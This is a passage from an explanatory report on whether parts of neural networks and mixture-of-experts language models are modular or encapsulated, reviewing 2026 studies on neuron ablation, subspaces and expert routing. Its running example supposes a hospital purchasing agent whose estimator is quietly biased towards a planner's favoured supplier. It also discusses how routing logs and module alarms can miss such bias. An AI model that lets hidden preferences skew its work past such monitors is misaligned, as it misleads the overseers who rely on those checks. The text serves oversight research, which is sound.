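| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is a double dissociation. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. With its language neurons switched off, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With its physical-reasoning neurons switched off, it wrote grammatical sentences with false conclusions. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker because the difference in the social row of the table was not statistically significant.

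Han and colleagues tested whether the grouping simply reflects vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can handle the words but fails the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another. They also tried to recover the four domains by grouping problems with similar wording. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best attempt scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap.

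The size of these losses should be interpreted cautiously, because swapping in values from the twin problem both removes the right information and adds wrong information. When the researchers instead set one model's formal-reasoning neurons to zero, the loss in formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9. For physical reasoning, the loss was 3.7 points rather than 14.9. Both losses were still several times larger than those in other domains, but the model kept most of its performance without these neurons.

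The separation also weakens as the sets of neurons grow. In the same model, replacing the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. A few highly specialised neurons seem to work alongside many that are shared across domains.

### Languages separate, academic subjects do not

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a combined 939,008 neurons of the relevant kind. For each neuron $n$ they measured its average activation $M_{d,n}$ on text from each domain $d$, and then calculated the domain's share of the total:

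$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}.$$

A neuron that responds equally to all four domains has a share of 25 per cent for each. The researchers counted a neuron as strongly selective if one domain's share exceeded 60 per cent.

They began with exam questions in four academic areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons passed the threshold. Yet a probe could identify a question's subject from the network's activations with over 85 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained this information even though no set of neurons was reserved for it.

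For each subject, the researchers then set the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons. The extra loss of accuracy, averaged within each model, was between 0.121 and 0.181 on the subject itself and between 0.031 and 0.076 on the others. In every model, the average extra loss on the subject itself was at least one and a half times that on the others, so Armstrong and colleagues overstate a little when they call these results flat.

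The separation between languages was much sharper. When the four domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed the threshold, depending on the model. Removing a language's neurons badly damaged the model's predictions in that language but barely affected its predictions in the others. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, the largest of the three models. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the Chinese ones cut the probability the model assigned to the correct next token by a factor of about 5,000 on Chinese text and by about 1 per cent on English text.

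Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts one set of weights and leaves many of the weights used for English unchanged. Biology and physics questions in English share most of their grammar and many of their words, so training on them adjusts mostly the same weights. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by training models on text with more or less overlap.

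Another of their findings suggests that a module's name may not describe everything the module does. They removed the "code" neurons and gave the models 150 mathematical word problems written in ordinary English, with no code. One model's accuracy was 18.7 per cent, compared with 36.0 when random neurons were removed instead. The corresponding figures were 5.3 and 29.3 in another model, and 18.0 and 34.0 in Mistral-7B. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the "Chinese" neurons also lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, although that is only 15 questions.

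The researchers labelled the neurons "code" because they found them by comparing Python programs with English, Spanish and Chinese prose, but the neurons also do other things. If the hospital's engineers switched off a "code" module to stop the purchasing agent from writing programs, the agent might no longer be able to add up an invoice. If they instead monitored the module to catch unauthorised programming, they could get an alarm every time the agent calculated a discount.

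### How both results can be right

Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, while Armstrong and colleagues found none for different academic subjects. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because making a verb agree, adding two numbers and guessing someone's feelings require different operations, whereas exam questions about history and anatomy may require much the same operation, recalling a fact and comparing it with the options. The code result also supports Han's grouping, which put arithmetic and code in a single formal domain.

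They also measured different things. Armstrong's method uses average activation to find neurons that are more active in one domain, while Han's uses attribution to find neurons whose changes affect the answer. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2 on arithmetic and 2 on everything else. Its share for arithmetic is only 25 per cent, so Armstrong's method would not select it. But if its activation is 3 on "86 + 15" and 1 on "86 + 16", and the model's answer depends on the difference, Han's method would give it a high score. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods like Han's may find neurons that theirs misses.

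Model size could matter as well. The smallest model in Han's main comparison has more than three times as many parameters as the largest in Armstrong's, and Han's analysis of GPT-2 suggests that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the reasoning. Neither group ran both methods on the same model with both sets of domains, a test that would show how much each difference contributes.

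Some modules may look separate because of the method used to find them. Armstrong's sets of neurons for different academic subjects had at most 1.6 per cent in common, even though removing any set caused fairly general damage. The method makes each neuron's shares across subjects add up to 100 per cent, so a neuron that ranks near the top for one subject is unlikely to rank near the top for another.

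Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, went further and required every neuron to belong to exactly one module. Their algorithm sorts neurons and text samples into paired groups, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its paired samples. This gives a useful map of which neurons tend to be active on which topics. The map is not evidence that the modules are separate, because the algorithm would have produced non-overlapping groups from any network.

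### Modules that no single neuron belongs to

Both Han and Armstrong looked for modules made of whole neurons. A network could instead keep two computations apart while spreading each of them over the same neurons. Take two neurons that carry two signals, $a$ and $b$, in this form:

$$n_1 = a - b, \qquad n_2 = a + b.$$

If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activations are 2 and 4. Half their sum is $a$, and half their difference, $(n_2 - n_1)/2$, is $b$, so an engineer can erase $a$ and keep $b$ by changing the activations to −1 and 1. An engineer who only tested the neurons one by one would conclude that the network had mixed the signals together, because switching off either neuron disturbs both. The signals lie along axes rotated by 45 degrees from the neurons' own axes. Researchers call such a set of directions a subspace.

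Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for modules of this kind. They allowed themselves three degrees of freedom. At the strictest level, each computation had to have its own neurons. At the next, the researchers could rotate the axes, as in the example. At the loosest, they could also stretch and skew them, within a limit. At each level they removed one computation's part of the network and measured the damage to two tasks, which they summarised in a double dissociation index:

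$$\text{DDI} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(t_A, t_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\bigr).$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the intended losses: the accuracy lost on task A when the researchers remove part A, and on task B when they remove part B. The collateral losses, $c_A$ and $c_B$, are the accuracy lost on the other task in each case. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 0.60 on task A and 0.10 on task B, while removing part B lowers it by 0.50 on task B and 0.15 on task A. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger collateral loss, or $0.50 - 0.15 = 0.35$, so a good result from one removal cannot make up for a poor result from the other. A score of 1 would mean that each removal eliminated all accuracy on its own task and did not affect the other.

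Saha and colleagues applied the index to small recurrent networks, which have 256 neurons and feed their own state back in at every step. Each network had learned 11 simple tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons computed their outputs with the tanh function, the index for these two tasks was 0.00 when the researchers removed whole neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they rotated the axes and to 0.47 when they could also skew them. Networks that used the softplus function instead scored 0.59 with whole neurons. Whether the modules were visible one neuron at a time therefore depended on which function the neurons used.

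The paper makes a similar argument about larger vision models and about language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but with weaker evidence. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for an image's content and style, and for a sentence's grammar and meaning. They judged success by retrieval, so in a good style subspace, for example, the images nearest to a given painting should share its style whatever they depict. In one vision model, images retrieved in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to match in style as images retrieved in the content subspace. When whole neurons were used instead of subspaces, the ratio was only 1.1. These results show that the two kinds of information can be separated, which is roughly what a probe shows. Saha and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether removing the content subspace would make the model lose its ability to recognise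 objects but keep its ability to judge textures.

Armstrong's failure to find neurons devoted to biology does not rule out a subspace devoted to it. The probe could tell subjects apart, as one would expect if such a subspace existed. To show that the subspace worked as a module, someone would have to remove it and find that performance fell much more on biology than on history.

### What a part needs and what it can use

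Even if all these modules are real, it doesn't follow that any of them is encapsulated. Removing neurons shows which ones a task needs, but encapsulation is about which of the available information a module can use.

Han's cross-domain results come closest to bearing on this. The model still added correctly after the researchers altered its top social-reasoning neurons, so addition did not need the normal activity of those neurons. But the addition problems contained no social information, so an arithmetic module with full access to such information would have passed just as easily. The same problem would arise if the hospital's engineers switched off the planner and checked the estimator's forecasts on days when the planner had no favourite supplier. The forecasts would stay the same whether or not the estimator had access to the planner's preferences.

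Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of leaks, because it changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. If a test accepted any forecast within 5 per cent of the true price, outside information could shift every forecast by 2 per cent without changing the score. In all these experiments, the researchers also let the effects of a removal spread through the network by any route. If a module's output changed, the removal might have cut off a signal the module should not have been receiving, or it might have altered one of the module's legitimate inputs.

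The equation that defines encapsulation, $f(x, s) = f(x, s')$, suggests a more direct experiment. An engineer would hold the module's declared inputs $x$ fixed, change the state of the rest of the network from $s$ to $s'$, and see whether the module's output changed. In practice there would be five steps:

1. Before running anything, specify which neurons or subspace make up the module, what counts as its output, and which signals are its inputs.
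2. Run the network on one prompt, and record the inputs and the output.
3. Run it on a second prompt that changes information elsewhere, while forcing the module's inputs to keep their recorded values.
4. Compare the two outputs.
5. Change the inputs themselves and check that the output responds.

Without the last step, a module that always produced the same number would pass. The engineer should also confirm that the changed information affects some other part of the network, because Fodor's definition requires that something else in the system can use information the module cannot.

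### Two estimators that look alike

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. The hospital's estimator forecasts the price of a box of gloves from the supplier's quote $q$ and last month's price $p$, its two declared inputs. Elsewhere in the agent, the signal $r$ is 1 if the planner prefers this supplier and 0 if it doesn't. Two versions of the estimator compute

$$f_{\text{sealed}} = 0.7q + 0.3p, \qquad f_{\text{leaky}} = 0.7q + 0.3p - 0.2r.$$

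With a quote of £10 and a price last month of £8, the results are:

| What the engineer does | Sealed estimator | Leaky estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it with no preferred supplier ($r = 0$) | £9.40 | £9.40 |
| Holds $q$ and $p$ fixed and sets $r = 1$ | £9.40 | £9.20 |
| Raises the quote to £11, with $r = 0$ | £10.10 | £10.10 |
| Removes the estimator | No forecast | No forecast |

Only the second row distinguishes them. The leak is 20 pence a box, compared with 70 pence for a £1 change in the quote. That might be too small to notice in an accuracy test, but it is enough to win the order for the planner's favourite whenever two suppliers are within 20 pence of each other.

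A single failure proves that the module is not strictly encapsulated, but passing shows only that it kept out the outside information in the trials that were run. The equation has to hold for every set of inputs and every pair of outside states, and an engineer can try only some of them. If the estimator used the planner's preference only when two quotes were almost equal, for example, it would pass every trial in which the quotes were far apart.

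Proof that a module is encapsulated would have to come from its connections. If every connection that could bring in outside information had a weight of exactly zero, the module's output could not depend on that information. Ordinary training rarely produces such exact zeros, and a transformer's shared residual stream makes proof harder still. Even a small change in weights can break the separation. In the two-neuron example, where $n_1 = a - b$ and $n_2 = a + b$, a later neuron that computes $0.5n_2 - 0.5n_1$ receives $b$ and none of $a$. If training changes the second weight slightly, so that the neuron computes $0.5n_2 - 0.49n_1$, it receives $0.99b + 0.01a$. Connection strength is also a poor guide to encapsulation, because with the original weights the neuron has strong connections to both neurons that carry $a$ but receives none of it.

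### How close the experiments have come

None of these studies held a module's declared inputs fixed while changing the rest of the network. The nearest is an experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which tried to trace the flow of information between clusters in a classifier of clothing images. The researchers took two groups of neurons, $X$ in an earlier layer and $Y$ in a later one, and disabled them separately and together. If $\ell$ is the resulting loss of accuracy, the extra damage from disabling $Y$ after $X$ is

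$$\delta(Y, X) = \ell(X \cup Y) - \ell(X).$$

Suppose disabling $X$ lowers performance by 8 points, disabling $Y$ lowers it by 5, and disabling both lowers it by 8.3. Then $\delta(Y, X)$ is only 0.3. In such cases, the researchers conjecture that all the useful input to $Y$ comes from $X$, because otherwise $Y$ would still contribute something with $X$ disabled.

That claim concerns what flows into a module, so it is more relevant to encapsulation than any of the results about specialisation. If $X$ were the only declared input to $Y$, an encapsulated $Y$ should produce a low $\delta$. But a low $\delta$ is only indirect evidence of encapsulation, because the researchers ignored extra losses of up to one percentage point and never fixed the output of $X$ while varying everything else. A group that received a little information from elsewhere, or information that did not help to classify clothes,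 would give the same result.

The tools for a proper test already exist. Han and colleagues replaced chosen activations in one run of a model with values from another run, which is what the third step requires. They used the technique to alter the neurons thought to perform a task. An engineer testing for encapsulation would instead use it to hold the module's inputs steady while a new prompt changed activations elsewhere in the model.

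The engineer could start with arithmetic, giving a model the problem "86 + 15" once alone and once after a sentence saying that the manager hopes for a total of 102. The declared inputs would be the activations that represent the two numbers and the plus sign. If those were held fixed, any change in the output of the arithmetic neurons would be a numerical version of Fodor's "wishful seeing". If the neurons produced the same output but the model still answered 102, the manager's hopes must have affected some later part of the model. In that case, but not the first, an overseer could recover the right answer by reading the arithmetic neurons directly.

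Listing the module's inputs would be difficult. In a transformer, information about the number 86 may enter at several layers and from several tokens, and the engineer would have to hold all of it fixed. An encapsulated module would seem to leak if the engineer missed a legitimate route, while listing too many routes would hide a real leak. Combining inputs from one run with surrounding activity from another may also create states the model never encounters in normal use, so a small change in the output might come from the strange combination rather than from a route that matters in practice.

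### What training is likely to produce

There is some reason to expect ordinary training to keep computations apart. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to do several kinds of reasoning about the same text at once, and that these would interfere with each other if mixed. For example, a model predicting the end of a detective novel may have to work out a suspect's motive and the path of a bullet in the same paragraph. If both computations used the same neurons, each could corrupt the other, and learning more about one subject could overwrite what the model had learned about the other.

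But this argument only explains why a model would exclude information that interferes with its predictions. Training rewards correct predictions, so if outside information improves a module's output, training will tend to strengthen the connections that supply it. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists because the visual system fails to use a relevant fact that the viewer knows. Ordinary training doesn't favour that kind of failure for its own sake. If the planner's preferred suppliers had usually turned out to be cheaper in the training data, an estimator with access to the planner's preference would learn to forecast lower costs for them, because doing so would improve its score on that data.

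## Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model encapsulated?

Ordinary training may or may not give a network separate parts, but the common mixture-of-experts design builds them in. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, each with its own weights, and runs only a few of them on each token. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026).

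An expert's weights could serve as a private database, which makes it look much like one of Fodor's modules, but whether it is encapsulated depends on what information reaches it while it runs.

### One token, four experts

After attention, an ordinary transformer layer runs a feed-forward network on each token's vector separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router and a set of experts replace that single network. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the two stages as additions to the residual stream. Without the steps that rescale the numbers, they look like this:

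$$h_t = x_t + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad y_t = h_t + \text{MoE}(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters the layer, and $y_t$ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The second stage has four steps:

1. The router holds a row of weights $r_i$ for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector by that row to give the expert a score, $s_i = r_i \cdot h$.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
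3. The layer picks the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and does not run the others.
4. Each chosen expert computes an output from $h$, and the layer adds these outputs together in proportion to their probabilities.

If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad \text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(h).$$

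The middle formula rescales the chosen experts' probabilities so that they add up to 1. Some models skip it and use $p_i$ directly.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent is a model of this kind, with four experts in a layer and $k = 2$. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this one has two. The first comes from a supplier's quote for gloves. The second reflects how warmly a manager praised that supplier in an earlier message, which attention has copied into the token's vector. If $h = (2, 1)$, the router's calculation is:

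| Expert | Router's weights | Score | Probability | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.087 | not run |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | not run |

Suppose expert A subtracts the second number from the first and puts the result in first place, returning $(1, 0)$. Expert B doubles the second number and leaves it in second place, returning $(0, 2)$. The layer's output is $0.731 \times (1, 0) + 0.269 \times (0, 2)$, or about $(0.73, 0.54)$. Adding this to the stream gives $(2.73, 1.54)$, which every expert in the next layer can receive.

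### The manager's praise gets in

Now suppose the quote is the same but the manager's message is more enthusiastic, so that attention writes 3 instead of 1 in the second position. The scores become 2, 3, −4 and 1, so the layer still chooses A and B, but their weights swap. Expert A now returns $(-1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, even though neither its own parameters nor the price it was supposed to be processing has changed.

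A fails the condition $f(x, s) = f(x, s')$ if its declared input is the quote, and passes only trivially, as any handful of neurons would, if its declared input is the whole vector. The vector already contains whatever attention and all the earlier layers have written there, so giving the estimator its own expert would not keep the planner's preferences out of its forecasts.

Two restrictions do limit the information an expert can use. Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output within that layer. An expert also receives information from other tokens only through attention. But the first restriction ends at the next layer, where the residual stream contains all the experts' outputs, and the second doesn't prevent attention from carrying over the manager's message.

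Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick showed that context affects which experts run in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about coding. In the first layer, the word went to many of the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank in later layers. In the hospital example, context also changes what a chosen expert computes.

### A general router with little to do

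Fodor expected a mind made of specialised modules to need something more general to deliver their inputs. A router fits that description, since it accepts every token while each expert handles only some of them. Yet it is usually just one grid of weights, $R$, whose rows are the $r_i$ above. If two tokens have the vectors $h$ and $h'$, their scores can differ only by a limited amount:

$$\lVert Rh - Rh' \rVert \le \lVert R \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

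Here $\lVert R \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch the difference between two vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version and conclude that experts' specialities come from how the model arranges its vectors, not from the router. If a genuine quote and a sarcastic one need different experts, attention and the earlier layers must already have separated their vectors. So the general-purpose work that worried Fodor still happens, but it happens before the router, in parts of the model that can use the whole text.

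Experts are partly like Barrett's enzymes, with each row of router weights acting as a recognition site. But an enzyme binds whatever fits it, while an expert is chosen only if its score is among the highest. In the hospital example, expert A was chosen with a score of 2, but it would not have been if two other experts had scored 3.

### Eleven subjects for one expert

An expert with access to everything in the stream could still have a single speciality, such as medicine, and an overseer would then know roughly what it was for. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this idea in *RouterInterp* on gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts in each layer, and on OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller model with 64 in each layer.

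The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of anatomy. For each expert, they found the 20 features that contributed most to raising its score above the threshold for being chosen. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

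An expert with one coherent subject should have all 20 of its features in one cluster, while 20 features assigned at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features occupied 11.3 clusters in the gpt-oss-20b layer tested and 10.8 in the OLMoE layer. One expert responded to herbs and spices as well as to C and C++ preprocessor directives. Another responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

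A count of 1 is a demanding standard, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. The researchers also assigned each feature to only one expert, which could remove features an expert shared with others and leave it with a more scattered set. Even so, 11 is about twice as close to the random figure as it is to 1, so it would be hard to describe such an expert by a single subject.

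Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce these mixtures. One is to avoid interference, which Han and colleagues also suggested as a reason for keeping computations apart. A single expert for both anatomy and surgery would often have to do both computations at once. Herbs and preprocessor directives rarely appear together, so one expert can store separate computations for them with little interference.

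The other reason is load balancing. Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn very little. Engineers therefore add a penalty for uneven use during training:

$$L = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and one chosen per token, the penalty is 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it sends everything to one of them with certainty. Suppose the training program calculates this over three medical articles. The penalty then pushes medical tokens towards all four experts, so none of them can keep medicine to itself.

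Wang, Bhagia and Min note in *EMO* (2026) that standard training does calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time, as OLMoE's did. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also cite an earlier experiment in which models trained this way used the same experts regardless of topic. This is some evidence for the load-balancing explanation, whereas Lasy and colleagues offer only a theoretical argument for the interference explanation.

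### How well a description predicts an expert's use

Lasy and colleagues next had a language model write a description of each expert from its 45 most important features. A second model read the description and had to work out which passages had used the expert. Out of every 100 passages, 15 had. The researchers scored the answers with a standard measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision, $P$, is the share of flagged passages that really used the expert, and the recall, $R$, is the share of real uses that the model flagged.

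The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A list of the 100 tokens that went to each expert most often scored 0.30 and 0.34, and flagging every passage would have scored 0.26. In one version of the gpt-oss-20b test, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, an overseer with 100 passages would flag about 20, be right about ten of them, and miss another five. The descriptions are clearly better than token lists, but they are not a reliable guide to what an expert is doing.

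Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and most of their descriptions scored above 0.8. But half of the passages in their test were positive examples, so flagging every passage would score 0.67. They also chose the positive examples from passages where the expert had an especially strong effect. When Lasy and colleagues tried the same method on their own harder test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

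Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to match their descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the word it was supposed to promote, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was idle 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so the average expert is idle 87.5 per cent of the time anyway.

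Both groups could be right if an expert performs one function strongly and many others weakly. A description based on the expert's strongest responses would then cover the main function, but an overseer who monitored all of its activity would mostly see the others.

Some experts may hardly specialise by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most-used experts for nine academic areas in three models. The sets for two areas overlapped by about 87 per cent on average, so two sets of eight would share seven or eight experts. But the researchers generally recorded the routing at the last token of each exam question. If the questions ended in the same format, that would explain part of the overlap.

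### Experts that read a single number

Smaller experts might have simpler jobs. In April 2026, Ternovtsii and Bilak published *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, which describes a model with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. The whole model has only 76 to 84 million parameters. Each expert computes

$$E_i(h) = u_i\, \sigma(d_i \cdot h),$$

where $d_i$ and $u_i$ are lists of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple curved function. The product $d_i \cdot h$ reduces the token's whole vector to one number, and that number determines how much of $u_i$ the expert writes to the stream. The router represents tokens and experts as directions in the same 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

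The researchers compared each $u_i$ with the model's vocabulary to see which words it promoted. One expert promoted "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promoted London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. Steering tokens towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23 per cent, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking the experts they had picked for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, which the researchers attribute to the router rarely sending tokens to those experts on the test prompts.

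Ternovtsii and Bilak's own count doesn't support their claim that their experts are single-concept "by construction". Only about 15 per cent were clear specialists in one concept. Another 65 per cent were moderately mixed, 12 per cent mostly collected very common tokens and stray symbols, and 8 per cent turned one kind of thing into another, such as a verb stem into an ending. An expert that reads only one direction in the stream can still respond to several concepts, because several concepts can push a vector in the same direction.

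These results are compatible with those of Lasy and colleagues, who argue that subjects have to share experts when there are more subjects than experts. A layer with 1,024 experts needs less sharing than a layer with 32. This model was also trained only on Wikipedia articles, so it may have had fewer subjects to divide among its experts than a large commercial model has.

The formula also brings these experts closer to encapsulation than ordinary ones. If $d_i \cdot h$ and the expert's weight in the sum stay the same, no other change to the vector can affect the expert's output. Engineers could establish that from the design alone. But any earlier layer can change $d_i \cdot h$. If attention writes the manager's praise along the direction $d_i$, the praise changes the expert's output just as a new price would.

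Context also affects which of these experts run. The researchers gave the model the word "bank" after "muddy river" and again after "The central". At the first routing step, the two sets of experts overlapped by only 14.3 per cent, the same overlap as two sets of four that share one member.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

EMO, a model from May 2026, separates experts in groups. Wang, Bhagia and Min assumed that the tokens in a document usually share a subject, so they made all of them choose from the same pool of experts during training. The router first averages its probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens. The pool is then the set of $d$ experts with the highest averages:

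$$D = \text{the top } d \text{ experts by } \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

Suppose the averages for experts A to D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool holds two experts, so it contains A and B. If the router gave C a probability of 0.6, A 0.2 and B 0.1 for some token, that token can no longer use C, and the router rescales A's and B's probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33.

The researchers randomly varied the pool size between documents so that the model would learn to work with pools of many sizes. They also calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, so that it could spread different documents across different experts without scattering the tokens of any one document.

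They trained EMO on a trillion tokens, along with a standard model of the same design. Each had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, including one shared expert that ran on every token. When the researchers clustered tokens by their routing, the standard model's clusters were for things like prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's were for subjects such as health and US politics, even though no one had given EMO subject labels.

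The main experiment tested whether a group of experts could work without the rest. For each exam subject, the researchers used a small set of examples to find the experts with the highest average routing probabilities, then deleted the others. When they kept 32 of the 128 experts, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. When they kept 16, it fell by about 3 points for EMO and 15 for the standard model.

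With all its experts in place, EMO performed about as well as the standard model but slightly worse on some tests. For example, it scored 12.0 per cent on a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with the standard model's 13.9. Its small groups of experts were also less useful for miscellaneous questions. In an earlier, shorter training run, they did worse than small models trained from scratch on the exams' "other" category, which the researchers left out of their averages.

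This experiment shows that some groups of experts can work without the others. Like Han's experiments, it doesn't show whether a group would use information from the others when they are present, which an encapsulated group would not do. The reduced model also keeps all of its attention and the shared expert, so it can still use everything earlier in the text when processing each token.

EMO's pools do block one source of information during training, because experts outside a document's pool produce no output while the model processes that document. But the hospital needs to separate information within a document, and EMO only separates documents from each other. The purchasing agent's prompt might contain the quotes, the budget and the manager's message, and EMO's rule would send them all to the same pool. A test of encapsulation would have to hold the quotes fixed while changing the message,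 and none of these studies did that.

### What a routing log records

Even if experts aren't encapsulated, the router's choices might be useful to an overseer. A hospital that ran gpt-oss-20b on its own machines could log the four experts chosen for each token in each of the model's 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from such logs, and it recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages.

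This is possible because the choice of experts can carry far more information than it takes to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088, which is less than 18 bits. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to $\log_2 35{,}960 \approx 15.1$ bits, and 24 layers can carry up to 363. Since the model uses some combinations much more than others, Nuriyev and Kulp lowered the limit to 206 bits per token.

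The hospital would therefore have to protect the logs as carefully as the text, including any patients' names in it. The finding is of limited use for oversight. The decoder shows that a log contains most of the text, but the managers already have the text and want to know what the agent did with it.

A log of which experts were chosen is much less informative about how much each one contributes. Herbst and colleagues point out that a chosen expert may add almost nothing to the residual stream, so they measure the size of its contribution, $g_i \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$, which such a log does not include.

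You also can't tell from a log whether the choice of experts mattered. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult maths problems. At the last layer, they replaced the eight chosen experts with 32 other sets of eight, one set at a time, and recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token. For about 79 per cent of tokens, the alternative sets gave the right token an average probability above 90 per cent. On these tokens, the router's own choice averaged 99.6 per cent and the best set averaged 99.8 per cent.

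On the hardest 7 per cent of tokens, however, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8 per cent of the time, whereas a random pick would have been best about 3 per cent of the time. Using the best set raised the average probability of the right token from 40 to 61 per cent. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the experts in a log were the right ones, because many others would have done equally well on easy tokens and some others would usually have done better on hard ones.

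Comparing logs across texts can also mislead an overseer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon went to nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The choice of experts differed only as the model wrote its answer, so a log of the prompt alone would not have shown the difference.

The same researchers ran maths solutions written by many AI systems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two systems' solutions to the same problem shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one system's solutions to two different problems. If the hospital set an alarm for unfamiliar experts, a supplier might trigger it merely by rewording its invoices.

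Logs are more promising for identifying what needs a closer look. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers gave their top expert a lower probability when the words of a text were shuffled or reversed, so a log that included probabilities could help flag strange inputs. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes a detector that uses routing in image-and-text models to select a prompt for reviewing an answer. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest watching for mismatches, such as a model using its creative-writing experts to answer a maths question. They have not tested the idea, but it makes more sense for EMO than for a standard model because EMO's groups follow subjects.

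A mismatch alarm would miss a purchasing agent that favoured one supplier, because the agent would be using its purchasing experts for purchasing. In the four-expert example, the manager's praise changed expert A's output from 1 to −1, but a log of the chosen experts would have listed A and B with or without the praise.

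## Can encapsulation be built in during training, and what does it cost?

No one has shown that ordinary training or the usual mixture-of-experts design produces encapsulated modules. Engineers can instead change training to discourage connections between a network's parts, control where the network stores what it learns, or restrict the information a part can use while the network runs. Only the last of these is encapsulation, but researchers have mostly worked on the first two.

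### Rewarding a network for its clusters

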